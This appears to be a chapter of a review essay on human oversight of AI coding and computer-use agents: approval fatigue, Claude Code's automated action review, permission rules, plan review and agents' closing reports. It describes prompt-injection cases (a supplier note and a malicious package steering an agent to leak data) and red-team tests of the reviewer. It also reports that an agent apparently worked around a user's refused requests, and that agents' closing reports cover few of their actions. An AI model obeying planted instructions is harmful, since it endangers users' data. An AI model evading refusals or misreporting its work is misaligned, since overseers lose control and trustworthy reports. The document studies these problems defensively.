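In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained how this automated action review works. Some actions skip it, such as reading files, which changes nothing, and editing files inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control. Narrow standing rules still apply, but auto mode ignores broad ones that would allow almost any command. The reviewing model checks everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

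The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the review and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. The review starts with a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model analyzes the case more carefully. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%.

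When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the person again. Users can also write rules that always trigger a permission prompt.

The reviewing model is worse at judging consent than at recognising danger. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 cases were in the test because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some of them.

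### One dangerous command each

For its trial, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated review.

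The testers blocked 143 commands and the review blocked 937. Anthropic reports that the review blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the review allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Review blocked | Review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

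The review alone caught 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Also requiring the person's approval would have raised this to 89.6% (943 of 1,053).

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but people and the review tended to make the same ones. People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the review also blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5.2%) that it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two well-disguised ones might account for this pattern.

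People also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in the session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the review's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more permission prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If testers who clicked through quickly reached 50 prompts more often, the comparison exaggerates the effect of fatigue.

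Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures to catch dangerous commands, because people missed about 83% of them even near the start. They may have brought habits from earlier work, paid more attention to the coding task than to the prompts, or not understood the commands. Fewer prompts would help with fatigue but might do little about the other causes.

Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result, because auto mode lets Claude Code work for longer without interruption. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own. A developer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of a month's work may read a command about that folder more carefully, but a developer with a deadline may read less carefully than a paid tester. People would have to do more than six times as well on their own projects to match the review, which seems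 unlikely for routine prompts but possible for a few they know are important.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

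Outside testers have attacked the review too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the review. In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

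In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that auto mode's review missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

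The trial also didn't measure how much people knew about the agent's work afterwards, only what they blocked. A developer who approves sixty commands has at least had the chance to see them, while one in auto mode may see only the result. Frequent prompts could therefore keep people somewhat better informed even if they are poor at stopping dangerous actions, though no one seems to have tested this.

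### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many approve them by reflex. Without the trial, the approval rate wouldn't support this conclusion.

The approval rate mostly reflects how often the agent proposes something acceptable. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and ten of the actions are dangerous. A careful user might refuse those ten and another twenty that are merely unhelpful, while a careless user might refuse thirty harmless actions and approve all the dangerous ones. Both would approve 97%. A user with perfect judgement who refused only the dangerous actions would approve even more, 99%. Measuring attention requires knowing which actions people refuse, so the trial included a planted command that everyone should have blocked. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans,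 which shows that they are willing to push back, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Fatigue may not explain all of the 33.6%, since people may also become less careful as they come to trust the agent. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Someone who clicks "allow" twenty times may just be in a hurry, and a standing rule based on those clicks would approve later requests without the person checking them.

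Many developers who carefully review an AI agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because an action can do harm that never appears in the code, for example by sending a password to another server.

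Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received.

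Refusing a permission request may not stop an agent from reaching the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. Each request covers one action, but the person refusing it may want to rule out every way of getting the same result.

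### Seven unwanted actions in one day

People caught far more of the unwanted actions in an experiment that resembled everyday life. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan recruited people in the United States who didn't work in software, and analysed results from 113 of them. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel to an airport and trip planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Every participant saw the same plain-language descriptions.

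Participants in the first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group each wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Arrangement | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
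|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Self-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The rules failed mainly because they left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions, 199 led to a prompt under an "ask" rule, and participants approved 133 of those. Only 15 more ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules stopped the other 31.

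Choosing "ask" for spending made sense, because a "never" rule would have blocked the airport ride people needed and an "allow" rule would have permitted the lounge pass. But 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private information, though they couldn't have known in advance that a "never" rule there would have blocked only overreach. Yan suggests offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one person while still asking about new recipients.

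It is less clear why people with rules approved so many of the prompts they saw. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risky cases, but the experiment didn't test this. People who wrote "never" rules would also have blocked some actions they were likely to refuse, so the remaining prompts would have been more acceptable. But this filtering can't explain the difference in the table, because the table counts every overreach action, whether or not it produced a prompt.

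Rules and approval of every action differed by about 20 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the difference was slightly larger among the people assigned at random. The smaller difference between rules and automated review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

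Some approvals were not mistakes, because Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, and a person can read a prompt for $12 travel insurance and decide that they want it. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of overreach. Personal preference is a harder explanation to accept for some approvals in the rules group, where 56 of the prompts concerned actions that the participant had said beforehand the assistant should never take. People approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details or given in.

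Participants reported high control under all three arrangements, although the rules group stopped the fewest actions. As in the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, how much control people felt was a poor indicator of what they prevented.

Whether an automated review helps depends partly on what happens after it flags an action. The model in the automated-review group flagged all seven overreach actions, yet people approved 46% of them. Claude Code's auto mode instead blocks the actions it flags and has the agent look for another way. If Yan's review had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport.

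### Why approval worked better in Yan's study

People who had to approve each action refused 14% of the bad ones in Anthropic's trial and 60% in Yan's. The two studies differed in several ways.

| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved actions | Professional testers doing coding work | People without software backgrounds |
| Length of session | Sometimes more than 50 prompts | 18 prompts |
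| Bad actions per person | 1 | 7 |
| What the bad action was | A clearly dangerous command | Something the task didn't call for |
| Bad actions refused | 14% | 60% |

Session length probably explains only a small part of the gap. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, so they had little time to tire, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions.

The share of bad actions may matter more. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions were bad, so anyone paying attention would soon have learned that the assistant often went too far. A tester who had seen dozens of harmless commands had no reason to expect a bad one. The research on vigilance and rare road hazards suggests that this difference in expectation would have a large effect.

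The users and their tasks differed too. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, and the prompts were about familiar things such as insurance and private messages. Anthropic's testers were interrupted by the prompts while doing their job, and had to work out what a command would do. Many developers also see dozens of prompts a day, so they may have learned to click through them before joining any study. Anthropic's testers should have been more likely to refuse the bad actions, since a dangerous command is a better reason to refuse than a lounge pass, but the other differences evidently outweighed this.

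Anthropic's result probably applies better to an experienced developer whose agent rarely does anything dangerous. Yan's may be closer to someone's first day with a new assistant, and could become less representative as that person gets used to the prompts or if the assistant improves and rarely takes unwanted actions. A researcher could test which difference matters most by running Yan's simulated day with 200 actions, keeping the plain-language prompts, and varying the number of unwanted actions from two to eighty.

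### Do reviewers of agents' code become less careful?

Many developers check an agent's finished code as well as, or instead of, its individual actions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in this kind of review over time. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten sets of agent-written changes to public software projects in 2025.

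The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

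Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer mistakes have more reason to approve and less to comment on. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They did find that approval was related more to a reviewer's experience than to the date, but the two are hard to separate because each person's experience grows over time.

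The median time between the agent submitting its code and a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This probably reflects longer queues rather than closer reading. The study is weaker evidence of declining scrutiny than Anthropic's trial because the commands planted in that trial were known to be dangerous. Planting the same bugs in code reviewed early and late would test whether scrutiny declined.

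### When a command hides its effects

Even a rested, attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the permission prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (some reports belong to both groups). Because the sample consists of public reports, it can't show how often such failures happen.

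For example, an assistant might ask permission to run a routine-looking command to build a program in a project that depends on a malicious package. During the build, the package reads the key that the user needs to log in to other computers. The prompt shows only the command, not the file containing the malicious code, so reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the theft.

An automated reviewer can have the same blind spot. Willison gives the example of a package whose instructions tell the agent to run a tool before running the tests. The tool supposedly downloads model files but actually steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. Anthropic designed its review to examine scripts that the agent writes, but the reviewer has no access to what the agent has read, and by default it allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists.

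In other cases the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

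Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
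| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

A better prompt takes longer to read. Replacing the short description with the full consequence added 17 seconds per decision, or about 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts. That person might soon start to skim. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the results can't show how well the longer prompts would work when nearly every request is safe.

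Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for permission much less often. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, lets an agent run commands but holds back its changes to files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and YoloFS held back the changes in the other three so the user could reject them. YoloFS still requires permission before an agent opens sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. The user can accept or reject most file changes at the end of the session, when the prompt can show what the commands did.

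## At which point in a task should the person decide?

With a system like YoloFS, the user makes most decisions about file changes at the end of a session. A user can also decide before the agent has done anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents, and found that the developers get involved at four points. The table applies these points to the cancelled flight.

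| Point | What the person does | On the cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Decides what the agent may do and how | Forbids fares above €300 |
| Reviewing the plan | Reads, edits or rejects the intended steps | Removes a search for trains |
| Intervening during the run | Pauses the agent, redirects it or takes over | Stops it when it searches for the wrong date |
| Checking the result | Inspects the finished work and corrects it | Reads the confirmation that evening |

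Early decisions are easier to change, but the person makes them with less information. Before the assistant searches for flights, a traveller can change anything for free but doesn't know which seats are left. After the assistant books a flight, the traveller can see which one it chose, but changing it may cost money.

### What developers do at each point

All the developers agreed that agents need limits, but they put very different amounts of work into setting them. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised a file of standing instructions and called it the most important asset. Others used the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, and one couldn't choose the model because another team had set up the agent. Developers based their limits on failures they had already seen or could imagine, so the limits may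 not cover new kinds of mistakes.

Developers often reviewed the plan by writing it together with the agent. They also divided large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, and some wrote the crucial lines of code themselves for the agent to build on. They did this because changing a design is easier before the code exists. They found it hard to know how much detail to give. One developer imagined asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent might write a program that always stops at T, when a good program would let its user set the length of the break.

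Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the tasks were small. In production software, an agent typically finished in less than about a minute. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through didn't work well. One developer found that the only solution was to stop an agent that had gone wrong, rewrite the instructions and start again.

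The developers talked most about checking results. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues might ask how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The developers took longer to understand code they hadn't written, and after each correction they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

They therefore took shortcuts. Some skimmed the agent's summary or accepted code because it had passed its tests. Some trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Others reviewed the plan instead of checking the result, assuming that if the plan was good, the work was too. That is safe only if the agent follows its plan.

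These interviews are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The interviewers asked separately about the time before, during and after a run, so the division into points partly reflects their questions. The interviews also took place in July and August 2025, and Anthropic now promotes models that developers can leave running for hours. People have more reason to check on a run that long before it ends, and more to catch up on when they do.

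### Does the person's involvement improve the result?

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested user involvement in planning and execution. They had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. About half the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the agent's plan. In both that group and the rest, about half could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan. Participants without control at a given stage had to accept what the agent produced at that stage. The agent's original plan was flawed for three of the tasks and sound for the other three.

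The table shows the share of tasks that ended with a correct result.

| | Agent carries out the plan alone | Person supervises each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plans alone | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of the differences between these averages is statistically reliable. Full involvement scored two percentage points higher than no involvement but required much more work.

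The averages combine effects in opposite directions. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step. The agent took only one action per step, so it always left one out, and nobody got a correct result without editing the plan. Only about 12% of the people who could edit it got a correct result. In the alarm task, the plan was already sound, and the ability to edit it lowered the success rate from about 92% to 78%.

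Editing improves results overall only if

*f* × *g* > (1 − *f*) × *d*,

where *f* is the share of plans that are flawed, *g* is the gain from editing a flawed plan and *d* is the loss from editing a sound one. With a gain of 12 points and a loss of 14, as in these two tasks, more than half of all plans would have to be flawed. These were the only two tasks in which editing had a clear effect on the result, so the threshold is a rough illustration. But the inequality also applies to better agents. As flawed plans become rarer, people who edit as freely as before will do more harm than good.

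He and colleagues also scored the plans themselves. Editing improved the flawed plan for the currency task, made no clear difference to a second flawed plan, and worsened the third flawed plan and all three sound ones. The damage to the sound plans is less surprising because they started with the highest possible score, but the alarm task shows that this damage could affect the outcome.

Supervising the agent as it worked helped most with the task of planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervision raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%. Reviewing the plan could not have prevented this mistake, because the itineraries appeared only after the agent had searched for them. Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended with a wrong result.

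Being able to edit a plan didn't help people judge whether to trust it. He and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one, and people in every group were right about half the time. Someone who trusted every plan would get the same score, since half of the original plans were sound, and people came close to doing that. The results for each task imply that people who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the sound ones and the same share of the flawed ones. He and colleagues suggest the flawed plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

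Editing plans also made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating. People who could edit the plans were less confident in them, but this didn't make their judgements more accurate. The drop in confidence might have been useful if it had been larger for flawed plans.

The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Current agents would probably avoid many of its mistakes, so the size of these effects is out of date. The problem with trust may last longer, because a more capable model could make fewer errors in its plans but ones that are harder to spot.

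Two features of the experiment also limited what involvement could achieve. Participants couldn't return to the plan once the run had started, so someone who noticed the missing currency transaction had no way to add it. Every task also came with a fixed description and a right answer, whereas a real traveller knows things the assistant doesn't, such as whether they would rather arrive late than get up at four. If plan review is mainly useful for adding such knowledge, the experiment would have missed most of the benefit.

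### Preventing bad actions or correcting them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied 48 people supervising agents on live websites. The participants used four strategies, which differed in how the person and agent divided the work and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as much once such an action was visible.

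This distinction matters because a strategy can reduce harm without making users better at supervising. Suppose an agent takes ten problematic actions in 100 tasks, and its user stops four of them. If planning halves the number of problematic actions and the user still stops 40% of them, three get through instead of six, even though the user is no better at catching mistakes.

A modest improvement in people's corrections would also have been hard to detect. When an agent takes fewer problematic actions, there are fewer chances to see whether people stop them, and 48 participants is few for comparing four strategies.

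The benefit from planning does not necessarily contradict *Plan-Then-Execute*, where editing plans did not raise average success, because the two experiments measured different things. A plan can keep an agent away from actions that nobody wants without helping it finish the task correctly. The experiments also used different agents and tasks.

No strategy was best on every measure of how participants felt about it. The qualitative results suggest that, besides having the means to intervene, people had to recognise when their judgement was needed. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, likewise warn that an available takeover button doesn't prove that control is effective.

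### A system that combines all four points

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets people decide at every point. Before a task, the user can list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent must ask before visiting any others. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question. It then shows a plan in plain language, which the user can edit directly or change by sending a message. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan.

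In one of their examples, an employee books a shuttle to work. The employee corrects the pick-up point in the plan, then watches the agent fill in the booking page. If the agent picks the wrong seat, the employee can pause it, choose another seat in the same browser window and hand control back. The agent can also ask for help, but it is instructed to try everything else first.

A separate check called an action guard asks the user to approve actions that may be hard to reverse. The developers label each type of action in advance, so that uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button could open a menu or make a payment, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval. At the end, the user can review the agent's actions step by step or ask follow-up questions about the answer.

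To estimate how much user involvement helps, Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 difficult questions that required research or calculation. The system answered 30.3% correctly on its own, 42.6% with a simulated user who ran on a stronger model but had no extra information, and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each question. It asked the user with extra information for help during the run in only 10% of tasks.

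These results are weaker evidence for occasional human help than they look. The simulated user also gave feedback on plans, which the 10% doesn't include, and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Its extra information included a plan written by a person, often with the answer in it. Mozannar and colleagues instructed it not to give the answer away, but it still did so in up to 6% of tasks. Because the user was a language model, it also didn't get bored or skim plans. *Magentic-UI* therefore shows that an agent can make good use of missing knowledge when a user supplies it, which *Plan-Then-Execute* couldn't test. It doesn't show that busy people would supply that knowledge as reliably.

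*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists Magentic-UI among three systems found in studies to perform better with a person involved than with full autonomy. For Magentic-UI, that finding comes from simulated users. Mozannar and colleagues also observed how 12 real people used the system to run three tasks at once, but they didn't compare those people's results with those of an agent working alone.

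At least seven of the 12 participants edited a plan before the agent carried it out, usually to add a preference. This fits the idea that people contribute most to a plan when they know something the agent doesn't. Three participants were disappointed because the agent didn't take their changes into account. Participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

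Few people wanted to follow the agent closely. One said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose", and several wanted to leave it running in the background. Some then struggled to work out what had happened while they were away. People who noticed a mistake late wanted to correct the step where it happened and rerun the task from there, but the system didn't allow this.

People's checks at the end ranged from a quick glance to reading the code and every screenshot. One person saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust the answer anyway. Another knew that a recipe was missing from a list but thought five out of six was good enough. Accepting the incomplete list may have been sensible, so an uncorrected mistake doesn't always mean that supervision has failed.

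In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* introduced a successor system that plans step by step so that it can change course more easily during long tasks. Users can still see what the agent is doing, take over, and approve actions at critical points, though the developers adjusted these approvals so that they no longer block useful work such as filling in forms. Planning step by step suits tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds, but it gives users less of the plan to review at the start.

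### Why do people reject more plans than actions?

Claude Code can also show users a plan for approval. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic's trial, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, is good evidence that people click through permission prompts. The difference in rejection rates is much weaker evidence that they think carefully about plans.

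One reason is that a plan covers many actions. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each action, independently of the others, and rejects any plan that contains an action they object to. The chance of rejecting a plan with *n* actions is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or about 39% for 16 actions. The user could therefore reject 39% of such plans but only 3% of individual actions, while examining each step of a plan no more closely than they would a permission prompt. This is only an illustration, because real objections aren't independent and many concern the whole approach.

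Users may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult or vague and the agent's first proposal is more likely to be wrong. Anthropic doesn't define rejection, so the 39% may include people who liked the plan but wanted a small change.

A rejection rate also can't show whether people reject the right plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans did so at least once, yet participants made sound plans worse and left most of the flaws in the currency plan. Anthropic could test plan review the way it tested permission prompts, by inserting a dangerous step into a plan and counting how many people notice it.

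Users' willingness to push back on plans fits the interviews, in which developers described planning as a negotiation that often took several rounds. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, because the agent hasn't started work. Refusing an action partway through can leave a task half finished.

### When the plan no longer fits

A person who approves a plan can decide only about what they can foresee. The traveller might approve a plan to book a direct flight for less than €300, and the assistant might then find that every direct flight at that price is full. The traveller now needs to make only one decision, whether to accept a stop or a higher fare, so the assistant doesn't need to ask for permission before each click of a new search.

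*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends that, during a run, users oversee changes to the terms on which they delegated the task instead of approving individual actions. Users would have fewer decisions to make, and it would be clearer why each one needs their judgement. This depends on the agent noticing that the terms have changed. For example, an agent that regards a train as an acceptable substitute for a flight won't ask about the change.

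For consequential or vague tasks, the same paper suggests a dry run, which previews the whole task before the agent does it. He et al. similarly propose that the agent first simulate the task, and that the person then decide whether to change the plan or supervise the run. They also suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step of the plan. In their currency task, this would have shown the person that a step called for two transactions but had only one expected action.

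A dry run gives the person some of the information they would otherwise get only at the end, while they can still change the plan without having to undo anything. It works best when the preview closely matches what will happen. An agent can test a code change on a copy of a project and show exactly which files it would alter. It can also show the traveller the 6:10 flight and its price, but the seat may be gone by the time they approve the booking.

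## What must an assistant show so that people know what it did?

A preview shows the traveller what an assistant will probably do. After approving it and spending half an hour on the phone to a hotel, the traveller still has to find out what the assistant actually did. Most agents offer three sources for this: a step-by-step record of the run, the original plan, and a closing report. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that people often rely on these sources instead of checking the work itself. People who do this can miss anything the sources leave out.

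### The record, the plan and the report

The record contains the most information. For the cancelled flight, it would list every page the assistant opened and every box it ticked, including the one for travel insurance. Its main weakness is its length. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. At that rate, twenty minutes of continuous output would take two to three hours to read.

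A record also covers only what the assistant did. If the assistant never searched the cheapest airline, the record won't mention it. Records usually don't distinguish the steps a task required from the choices the assistant made among several options, such as assuming that the traveller has only hand luggage.

The assistant's plan is short enough to read, but it only describes what the assistant intends to do. A plan such as "Search three airlines and book the earliest arrival" doesn't show whether one airline's website failed to load.

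The closing report is the most convenient source but the least independent, because the model that did the work also wrote the report. Mitchell and colleagues argue that human oversight means little unless the person can see into the process independently. Some step-by-step records have the same weakness. Software can log each action automatically, but some interfaces, such as Magentic-UI, also show the agent's own descriptions of its steps.

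### Errors that people miss

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first is evidently the session with three simultaneous tasks that Mozannar and colleagues also described. In that study, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. Ten of the 16 were on one question, how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

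In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent had asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In another task, the participant believed the agent's record, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

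The second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong.

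| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own questions, so the specification may have done best partly because its questions were easier. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Visiting the aquarium's website, finding the prices and multiplying them is a reasonable process, but it gives the wrong answer if one of the prices is a guess, and a flowchart of the process doesn't show the guess.

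For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record, so clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. The counts below follow from the published averages. Confidence ranges from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
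| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they found no more of them. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two answers, neither of which came from catching an error. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence after accepting a wrong answer is barely distinguishable from no effect.

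If that rise in confidence is real, it matters more than the 41 seconds saved, because people use their confidence to decide whether to check again. With the ordinary record, people who had accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who had accepted a right one, and a user who felt that doubt could have opened the aquarium's website to check. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally sure, so doubt no longer helped users tell which answers to check.

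The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly treated as met also got a check mark. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Do closing reports match what agents did?

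Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plans, action logs and closing reports from a collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a weak sign that the developer will change the code.

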